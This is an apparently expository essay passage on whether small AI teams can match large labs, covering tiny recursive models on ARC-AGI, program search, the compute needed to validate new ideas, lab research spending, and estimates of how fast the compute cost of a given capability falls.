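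A model might also get past the limits of human data by practising. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, a key contributor to DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. Their premise, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), is that progress from human data alone is slowing. OpenAI's base models have improved steeply since then, which is evidence against the premise in 2026, though human data could still run out later.

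The best support for the prediction comes from systems with a clear measure of success. AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, practised on each problem before solving it. Tandon and colleagues write that a language model wrote a series of easier problems related to the hard one, and the system then learned from them by reinforcement learning. This method combines a language model with learning from experience, and is also a form of test-time training.

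A game has a winner and software can check a formal proof, but nobody has a comparable score for most human work. A company that waits a year to learn whether a business plan was good gets one data point. Practice in simulation is much quicker but needs an accurate simulator, which is one reason to build world models. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes a direction for the field but doesn't settle how to supply rewards for this kind of work. Part of what it recommends has become ordinary practice, since the large developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

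Learning from experience seems unlikely to favour a small team. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes an essay on this approach that builds on "The Bitter Lesson". Every attempt an agent makes uses computation, and AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games. A small group could find a better algorithm for learning from experience, but the group could use it only if it needed far less computation than the known ones.

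### Small models that refine an answer in loops

The results that most resemble the old picture of a small team come from puzzles. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule behind them to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters trained on about 1,000 examples, and claimed a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, modelled on the brain. Its developers described it as a viable alternative to the written chains of thought that language models use.

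ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, checked the claim in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but saw no meaningful progress in the second. It then ran an ablation, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time to see what each contributed.

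The brain-like hierarchy contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, substituted without tuning, scored within about 5 percentage points of the original. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for another attempt. One extra round added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Training with the loop mattered more than using it afterwards. A model trained with up to 16 rounds did over 15 points better on its first attempt than one trained without the loop.

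Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the loop and simplified the rest. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It holds the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a scratchpad z, a set of numbers that carries its reasoning from one step to the next. The network repeats two operations:

z ← net(x, y, z), six times  
y ← net(y, z), once

Three such cycles make a round, and the model runs up to 16 rounds. That is up to 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 passes through the same two layers, which makes the computation as deep as that of a 672-layer network. In a Sudoku, the model might put a 5 in a row that already has one in the first round. The scratchpad can carry the conflict into the next round, where the model changes the cell. During training, the researcher compares y with the correct solution after every round, so the network is trained to improve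 a flawed draft.

On a set of very hard Sudokus, TRM solved 87.4%, against 55.0% for HRM. On ARC-AGI, Jolicoeur-Martineau gives these scores:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar network, single pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
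| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The small models' scores come from public puzzles, where HRM did about 9 points better than on hidden ones. A similar drop would leave TRM roughly level with Gemini 2.5 Pro on ARC-AGI-1. Grok 4 already scored well above both, and later frontier models have surpassed all these scores.

The result is still striking for a single-author paper. Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4. The paper won first place in the contest that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) mentions an even smaller system, CompressARC, which reached 20–34% with 76,000 parameters.

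### Why the puzzles are a special case

"About 1,000 examples" understates the training data. HRM trained on 960 sets of puzzles, and its developers created as many as 1,000 versions of each by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. The training data included the worked examples, but not the answers, for the test puzzles. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles, the model scored 31%, compared with 41% on the full training data. Most of its ability therefore came from studying the test puzzles' examples rather than other puzzles.

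HRM also doesn't look at the worked examples when it answers. It receives the new grid and an identification number, having learned during training which rule goes with each number. Without more training, it can't attempt a puzzle whose number it has never seen. TRM works the same way. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), its accuracy falls to zero if it is given the wrong number. Taking a vote over 1,000 versions of each puzzle adds about 11 points. TRM reaches most of its accuracy after the first step of recursion, which agrees with ARC Prize's finding that the loop helps mostly during training. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that a version that reads the examples directly had worked well on larger sets of puzzles, but ARC Prize didn't test this.

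A language model can try a new puzzle as soon as it reads it, while these systems have to train for it, which makes them in effect another useful kind of test-time training. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that language models also do better on such puzzles when their weights are temporarily changed than when they are only shown the examples. This training takes computing power at the time of use, which the number of parameters doesn't reflect. ARC Prize paid $148.50 to train and run HRM for 100 puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes that a small network that loops hundreds of times doesn't save computing power in proportion to its size.

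The most important limit on the small-team claim is that TRM got worse when it got bigger. Doubling its layers, with fewer loops to keep the computation similar, lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because the larger network memorised the small data set. Jolicoeur-Martineau writes that the field still needs scaling laws for such networks and that nobody has a theory of why the recursion helps so much. TRM gives one fixed answer to each question, so it can't write text. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites about a dozen follow-up papers, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's Sudoku score from 54.5% to 96.9%, but a higher Sudoku score doesn't bring a network any closer to general ability. The loop could be useful inside a large model, which seems to me more likely than the loop replacing one.

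### Searching for programs

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, favours a method that makes the rule explicit. A system searches for a short program that turns each example's first grid into its second, then runs the program on the new grid. Researchers call this induction, in contrast to transduction, where a network produces the answer directly. HRM and TRM are transductive, and ARC Prize suspects that this will keep them from generalising, because whatever rule they have learned remains implicit in their weights.

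Suppose the rule is "mirror the grid, then turn blue cells red". A system with 50 basic operations, such as mirroring, cropping and recolouring, has only 50² = 2,500 two-step programs to try. At eight steps there are 50⁸, or about 39 trillion. Chollet proposes letting a neural network guide the search. If the network can narrow each step to five plausible operations, 5⁸ or about 390,000 programs remain, and a computer can check them all. A program that reproduces every example is probably right. If it is, it will work on any grid of the same kind, and the system has learned an exact rule from two or three examples, which a neural network rarely does.

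The method works well on grids because people can write down the basic operations and the examples provide a check. Neither condition holds for most of what people do. Nobody knows a set of basic operations for negotiating a contract, and two examples of a good contract wouldn't rule out a bad one. The method also needs a good neural guide. The obvious candidate for programs in general is a large language model, which makes search another addition to the existing recipe. The two approaches can also work together, and Wen-Ding Li and colleagues won a 2024 ARC Prize paper award for a method that combines them. Coding agents already do something similar, though without Chollet's systematic search, when they write a program, run tests and try again.

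### What a new paradigm would look like in the data

A new method that beats the old one on a benchmark is a new paradigm only if its advantage grows with computing power, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Suppose loss falls as C^(−0.05) with the old method and as C^(−0.10) with a new one, where C is computing power measured in multiples of some small budget at which the two losses are equal.

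| Budget | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new method | Budget at which the old recipe matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 10,000 |

The new method's advantage grows from a factor of 10 at the second budget to a factor of 100 at the third, whereas a refinement's would be the same at both. Two points could show this pattern by luck, so a convincing test would need at least three or four budgets spanning a hundredfold range or more, with equal effort spent on tuning both methods. It would have to count the computing power used to run the model as well as to train it, or it would miss computation used by HRM's repeated loops and voting. The steeper curve would also have to appear on several unrelated tasks that the inventors didn't choose, including hidden ones.

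None of the methods here has passed such a test. Tandon and colleagues came closest to running one, testing five model sizes from 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Their method's lead over full attention shrank as computing power grew and then stayed roughly level, so its curve is about as steep as the transformer's. V-JEPA 2 improves with size, but Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the competing models were trained on different data, so nobody can compare the curves. TRM has no rising curve so far. These early results come from small budgets and don't rule out a steeper curve for a later version.

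A better method may also look worse at first. Suppose that at budget 1 the new method in the table had a loss of 1.12, against 1.00 for the old recipe, and that the old recipe could reach 1.12 with a tenth of the computing power. The curves would then cross only at budget 10. A team limited to budget 1 would find that the new method did worse and might well give it up.

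## How much computing power it takes to find and prove a new idea

An idea passes through three stages on its way to becoming a leading AI system, and each needs a very different amount of computing power. First, researchers have the idea and demonstrate it on a small problem. Then they or others validate it by showing that its advantage holds as models get bigger. Finally, a developer uses it to build the strongest system it can. Demonstrating the transformer took one machine with eight graphics processors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for three to five and a half months to build GPT-4.5. A small team could raise money for building once it had convincing results, but it would have to pay for much of the validation first. Most of the disagreement is about how much computing power validation takes.

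### What past breakthroughs used

Sutskever told Patel he doubts that computing power is still the bottleneck for proving new ideas. In the 1990s, he said, some people had good ideas, but their computers were too small for a convincing demonstration. He noted that AlexNet used two GPUs and recalled that the transformer took 8 to 64. He also cited OpenAI's o1, which was arguably not the most compute-heavy project of its time.

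Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this kind of claim more systematically. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the operations for every model the researchers trained, and noted the speed of their hardware. Training the models for the transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of GPT-4's training compute, including the experiments that removed parts of the design to see whether they mattered. A single H100 at 40% of its rated speed could do that in about fourteen hours.

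Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap on computing power. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once. Researchers used the equivalent of almost 500 H100s to test a 2021 method for splitting a model across processors.

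The innovations that survive are mostly the older ones. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of computation, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computation a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per innovation nearly doubled annually. Of the eight innovations from 2024, seven used at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, over 1,600 times as much as the transformer paper.

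Even so, the costs are modest. Epoch AI puts the usual price of renting an H100 at about $2 an hour. At that price, with the chips running at 40% of their rated speed, the largest entry in the catalogue (3.85 × 10²³ FLOP) would cost about $270,000. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. A start-up could easily pay for that computation, which would cost about $700,000, but many university groups could not.

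These figures support Sutskever's view of how much computing power it takes to demonstrate an idea. They are weaker evidence about how much it takes to validate one, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, and only some of those papers tested it at large scale. He also couldn't count unpublished failed experiments, or anything that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept private. His totals are therefore a lower bound on the computing power researchers used, but perhaps not on what they needed, since a group with less might have used it more carefully.

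Innovations that took little computing power also didn't usually come from small organisations. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities produced the other seven. Developers citing their own work may explain part of that imbalance, and Barnett noticed this in DeepSeek's case.

### What the large developers spend on experiments

Sutskever told Patel that his company trails its larger rivals by less in computing power for research than in money raised. He said the large firms spend much of the money they raise on inference and also need a big staff to build and sell products. Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Sutskever's company had raised in total. Sutskever replied that the large firms split their computing power among many projects and kinds of data.

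The published figures support only part of Sutskever's case. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing power for inference and about $5 billion on computing power for research and development, so inference was only about a quarter of the total. The estimates are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI had spread its research costs over several years. The estimates leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

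Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $500 million, went on the training runs that produced released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Patel's figure was therefore a little high for experiments alone, but roughly right.

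Sutskever's point about fragmentation is stronger. If OpenAI had divided the $4.5 billion evenly among ten lines of research, each would have received $450 million. A start-up spending $1 billion a year on chips could have put twice that into a single idea. But OpenAI can move money to whichever line looks promising, and its budget is growing fast. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If a third of that went to experiments, each of the ten lines would get about $1.7 billion.

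Denain and Wu also looked at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | R&D computing power | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company behind the frontier should be able to skip some experiments, because it can read what others publish, copy their designs or train on the output of their models. MiniMax fits this pattern. Anthropic says it extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about catching up, because they have data on only three companies and the margins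 of error are wide.

Their figures do show that exploration costs several times as much as the final run, even for companies that have others to learn from. A team with a truly new method would have nobody to learn from. If its spending followed OpenAI's pattern, it would spend about $280 million on other research for a $30 million final run. The ratio is probably lower in operations than in dollars, because experiments keep chips less busy than long training runs do.

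### Ideas whose value grows with scale

A small test is a good guide only if an idea that helps a small model also helps a large one. Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the gap between LSTMs and transformers widened with computing power, have the most direct evidence that this is often not the case. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, all the improvements they tested together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the network, brought the total to less than 100 times.

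Extending their curves to the budgets of 2023 brings the total much closer to the earlier estimate:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The factor of 352 comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers, the 2.6 from improvements that help equally at every scale, and the 3.7 from a change in how developers divide computing power between parameters and data. On a logarithmic scale, the 352 and the 3.7 make up 88% of the total, so two ideas that became more valuable as developers used more computing power may account for most of the progress. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods together might have given only about a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over a decade.

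A small test can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that models grow faster than their training data. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at the same rate. The two rules perform almost equally well at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, and differ clearly only at larger budgets. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original models. OpenAI was well funded, yet its experiments were too small to show which rule was better. By Barnett's count, the Chinchilla study took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the transformer paper.

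Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a group that can't afford large models may never discover methods whose value appears only at scale.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the study for extending its curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and the revised version still relies on a long extrapolation. An idea's value might not depend on scale in small experiments but depend on it in larger ones, or the reverse. Better data could instead explain much of the measured progress, and Epoch AI thinks it explains more of the recent gains, which came without much growth in training compute. If so, small tests may be a better guide than the 88% implies.

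Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the same question on individual ideas. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears only with more computing power. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one change at a time. The gain below is the number of training steps the ordinary model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the changed model needs to reach the same loss. A gain under 1 means the change made training less efficient.

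| Change | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (shares keys and values to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps numbers in the network in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings (mark the order of tokens) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
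| The two independent changes plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A laboratory with only the smaller model would have rejected both attention changes, which developers of large models now use in various forms. It would also have overrated the supposedly independent changes, whose combined gain fell by about half when the model doubled in size. But the experiment is very small. It has only two model sizes, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas full training of the larger model takes about 600,000. In the larger model, both attention changes ended with a slightly lower loss than the ordinary model, which is hard to reconcile with gains below 1. The pattern is suggestive, but the exact figures aren't reliable.

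The transformer is a partial answer to these worries. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent, but in the original paper it matched or beat the best earlier translation system using at most a twentieth of the computing power. Its advantage grew with scale but was obvious on eight GPUs. Sutskever argues that a company doing something different doesn't need the largest scale to prove its idea, and his argument is strongest for ideas like this.

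### An idea that gains 2% in a small test

Many useful ideas start with a much smaller advantage. Suppose a laboratory has an idea that is worth 2% when it trains a model with 10²¹ FLOP, meaning that the model does as well as an ordinary one trained with 2% more computing power. At 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, the idea is worth 30%. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the loss changes by a factor of

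1.02^(−0.05) ≈ 0.999 in the small test  
1.30^(−0.05) ≈ 0.987 in the large one

So the laboratory is looking for an improvement of 0.1% in the small test and 1.3% in the large one.

Two training runs of the same model end with slightly different losses because they start from different random numbers. Suppose chance typically moves the loss by 0.2%. The difference between two runs then varies by about 0.2% × √2 ≈ 0.28%, almost three times the 0.1% improvement the laboratory hopes to see. To be reasonably confident of that improvement, it would have to train each version about 32 times. At 10²⁵ FLOP, one run of each would be enough.

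Now suppose the laboratory has the fifty ideas that Patel asked about, and 49 of them are worthless. If it tests each idea once in a small run, about 18 of the worthless ones will appear by chance to improve results by more than 0.1%. The results don't distinguish the good idea from these, so the laboratory could reasonably drop it.

The table shows the cost of testing all fifty once, plus one ordinary model for comparison, at the same prices as before. It assumes that the idea's value grows smoothly with scale.

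| Computing power per run | Worth of the idea | Fall in loss | Cost of one run | Cost of 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2% | 0.1% | $700 | $35,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 15% | 0.7% | $70,000 | $3.5 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 30% | 1.3% | $7 million | $350 million |

A university group can afford only the tests in the top row, and would probably miss the good idea. A well-funded start-up could test all fifty ideas at 10²³ FLOP each, where the good one would stand out clearly, and then run the best five at 10²⁵ FLOP each, for a total cost of about $45 million. So Patel's objection is close to decisive against a team with a few graphics cards, but much weaker against a company that has raised billions.

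The real cost would be higher, because a new method usually needs its own settings. A fair test might take ten attempts per idea, which would raise the cost to around $450 million. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD, an older training algorithm, when the model processed more than 128 passages at a time. They also point out that researchers took years to learn how best to scale transformers, and that another architecture might need similar effort. This is a bigger problem for a new paradigm than for a refinement, which can keep most of the settings already found.

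Large firms also screen ideas in small runs, so they can miss good ones in the same way, but their advantage is that they can use larger screening runs.

### Whether better researchers can make up for less computing power

Advocates of small teams often say that good judgement can replace brute force. A talented researcher chooses better experiments and needs fewer of them. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard formula for it:

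F = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective amount of research, K is the computing power for research, L is the researchers' labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. If σ is near 0, it needs both in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding computing power achieves nothing.

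Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they could measure how strongly the companies shifted from researchers to computing power. Their estimate of σ was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically no different from zero. The two estimates differ because the largest models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. A single operation cost less each year, but an experiment near the size of the largest models cost more, and the companies still paid for such experiments.

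The two answers differ greatly for a small laboratory. Suppose it has as many researchers as a large firm but a tenth of the computing power, and γ is one half for illustration. If σ is 2.58, the laboratory does 46% as much effective research as the firm, and it could match the firm if its researchers were two and a half times as productive. If σ is near zero, it does 10% as much, and more productive researchers would not help.

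Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year spent a third as much on research computing as on training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the estimate based on frontier experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models what happens when AI systems do research, leaves the question open, noting that computing power for experiments could still be a strong complement to research labour.

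For a small team, it may be more useful to ask how small an experiment can be and still predict the result of a large one. If a test at a thousandth of the largest scale is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one large one, and good judgement matters a lot. The work of Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt that such small tests are reliable for the most important ideas.

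### Ideas that nobody has counted

All this evidence comes from ideas that the current paradigm kept, or from companies that were mostly scaling it up. Barnett's list contains only techniques that went into two transformer models. Gundlach and colleagues compared two architectures, but both learn the same way, by predicting text. Nobody has a comparable record for ideas that would replace the paradigm, so proving one could take much less or much more computing power than these studies suggest.

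The computing power needed could be much lower if the new method resembles human learning. By one brain-based estimate, a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $200,000 of rented chips. A team could then test an idea at full size for less than the largest experiment in Barnett's catalogue, and fifty such tests would cost about $10 million. Because the tests would be full size, validating the idea would be almost the same job as building the system.

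The computing power needed could be much higher if the method beats today's recipe only at the scale of the largest current models. A single run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $700 million at the same prices, so only a few firms could find out that the method worked. Researchers rarely publish ideas that do badly in small tests, and nobody knows how many of those ideas would have succeeded in large ones.

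## How fast the computing cost of a given capability falls

Once somebody has shown that a capability is possible, other developers can usually reach it with less computing power, and the amount they need keeps falling. People who expect small teams to matter often point to this trend, because it means a small group will eventually be able to afford capabilities that only the largest companies can afford now. How long that takes depends on the rate of decline, which is hard to pin down. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives the range of estimates as a 3- to 60-fold drop per year.

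### Two models with the same score

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, owed to better methods. The simplest way to measure it is to find an older and a newer model with the same score and divide the older one's training compute by the newer one's. If that ratio is R and the newer model came out m months later, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of

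R^(12/m)

According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, scores 133, and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Training compute therefore fell by a factor of 6.4 in 21 months, or about 2.9 per year (6.4^(12/21) ≈ 2.9). Since DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher, the compute needed to match GPT-4's score probably fell faster than that.

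Another pair of models gives a very different rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a fall of 10^(12/7.5) ≈ 40 times a year. It reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run. But the two base models, which lack the training for long reasoning, performed about equally, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the tenfold saving.

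Comparing a single pair of models can also give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that this implies the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed to.

The measured rate also depends on the target score. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every 20 days. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the rate is faster for hard targets because early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach them, so nearly all of the improvement is attributed to better methods.

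### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers try to avoid these problems by using many models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. They started from the Chinchilla study's formula and assumed that each parameter and each token of data became more effective by a constant percentage every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss (prediction error) halved about every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

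That figure became the standard one, but it covers only pre-training, not reasoning training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The writer of Epoch AI's newsletter, who worked on the study, now calls that assumption clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote a study on compute bottlenecks, has argued that it could make the estimate much too high or too low.

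Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, S, and related it to training compute F:

S = k · log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with computing power, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their central values, that is

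e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point of the estimate is k, which measures how much extra computing power helps and could be estimated only from twelve of Meta's Llama models. When k is low, better methods have to account for more of the progress. The k from Llama's second generation implies that the computing cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 4 a year, and the k from its third implies a factor of 20. With all the uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50. Following the most efficient models over time, instead of the most capable ones, gives a central estimate of 9.

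Scher estimated the rate without the formula. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computing power than any before them. The computing power needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score, and by about 60 in an average weighted by his own judgement. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to nearly 30,000. The highest came from a score that Grok 3 reached first, with a very large training run, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less computing power.

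A commenter suspected that the result depended mostly on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are better tuned to the tests. Their forecasts were still close. Scher predicted that by September 2026 someone would match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier with 20 times less computing power, and the commenter predicted about 13 times less. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, and the best models of July 2026 scored lower on the new version than that DeepSeek model did on the old one in 2025, so current scores can't be used to check either forecast.

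Falling prices offer a separate check. In another 2025 study, Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly the price of getting a given score from a model fell, using only open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and removing the effect of cheaper chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses their result for a set of graduate-level science questions, where the price fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. This figure reflects the cost of running models, not training them.

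| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, leading models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 around his own best guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, the author's judgement | 10 | 2–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Running open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |

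Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate how quickly followers can repeat what a leader has done, which Scher calls catch-up, from how much the leaders' own methods improve, which determines what they can do next. Followers should move faster, because they know the goal is reachable and can learn from the models that reached it. Computing costs falling roughly 10 to 20 times a year for catch-up and 3 to 10 times a year for the leaders' methods would fit most of the evidence, but the ranges are so wide that neither figure deserves much confidence.

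### Copying stronger models and tuning to tests

Some of the measured progress isn't efficiency in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2. If the computing power needed for a given result had fallen tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's developers would have needed about a million times less of it than GPT-2's for the same result. An article in Epoch AI's newsletter calls this hard to believe, because the two models' designs are fairly similar. It suggests that better data explains a lot of the gain, along with a few ideas that became more valuable as developers used more computing power.

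Better data often means data from a stronger model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took only 3% of the computing power used to train the teacher. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the small model's training is counted, but training both models took 103% of the original computing power. Distillation also mostly helps developers reach a level that already exists. A company whose largest run so far was 10²⁵ FLOP can use it to make a copy of that model that takes less computing power to train, but not to make a much better model with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

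Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled and found that the computing needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year. Including those models made little difference, but that small difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Scher included distilled models because a real follower will use whatever help is available. That makes sense for estimating how quickly a capability will spread, but not for judging whether a small team could get ahead with a new method, since nobody would yet have a stronger model of that kind to copy.

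Tuning to tests is harder to correct for. Developers can train on tasks similar to those in public benchmarks, and the questions can leak into training data. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The true factor could be smaller, because some private testers run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance.

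An error of that size matters a great deal when one converts it to a yearly rate. Suppose a follower appears to match a leader after 7.5 months with a tenth of the computing power, but really needs 15 months to do so on tasks it hasn't prepared for. The rate drops from 40 times a year to

10^(12/15) ≈ 6

If the same fall in cost takes twice as long, the yearly factor shrinks to its square root. Tuning to tests could therefore explain much of the gap between the highest estimates and the lower ones.

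### From $100 million to $1 million

If a training run costs $100 million today, repeating the result will cost $1 million once methods are 100 times more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, that takes ln(100)/ln(r) years. Chips also get cheaper, cutting the cost of the same computation by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the total cost falls by a factor of 1.3r a year.

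| Yearly fall in compute needed | $1 million, better methods only | $1 million, with cheaper chips | $10,000, with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

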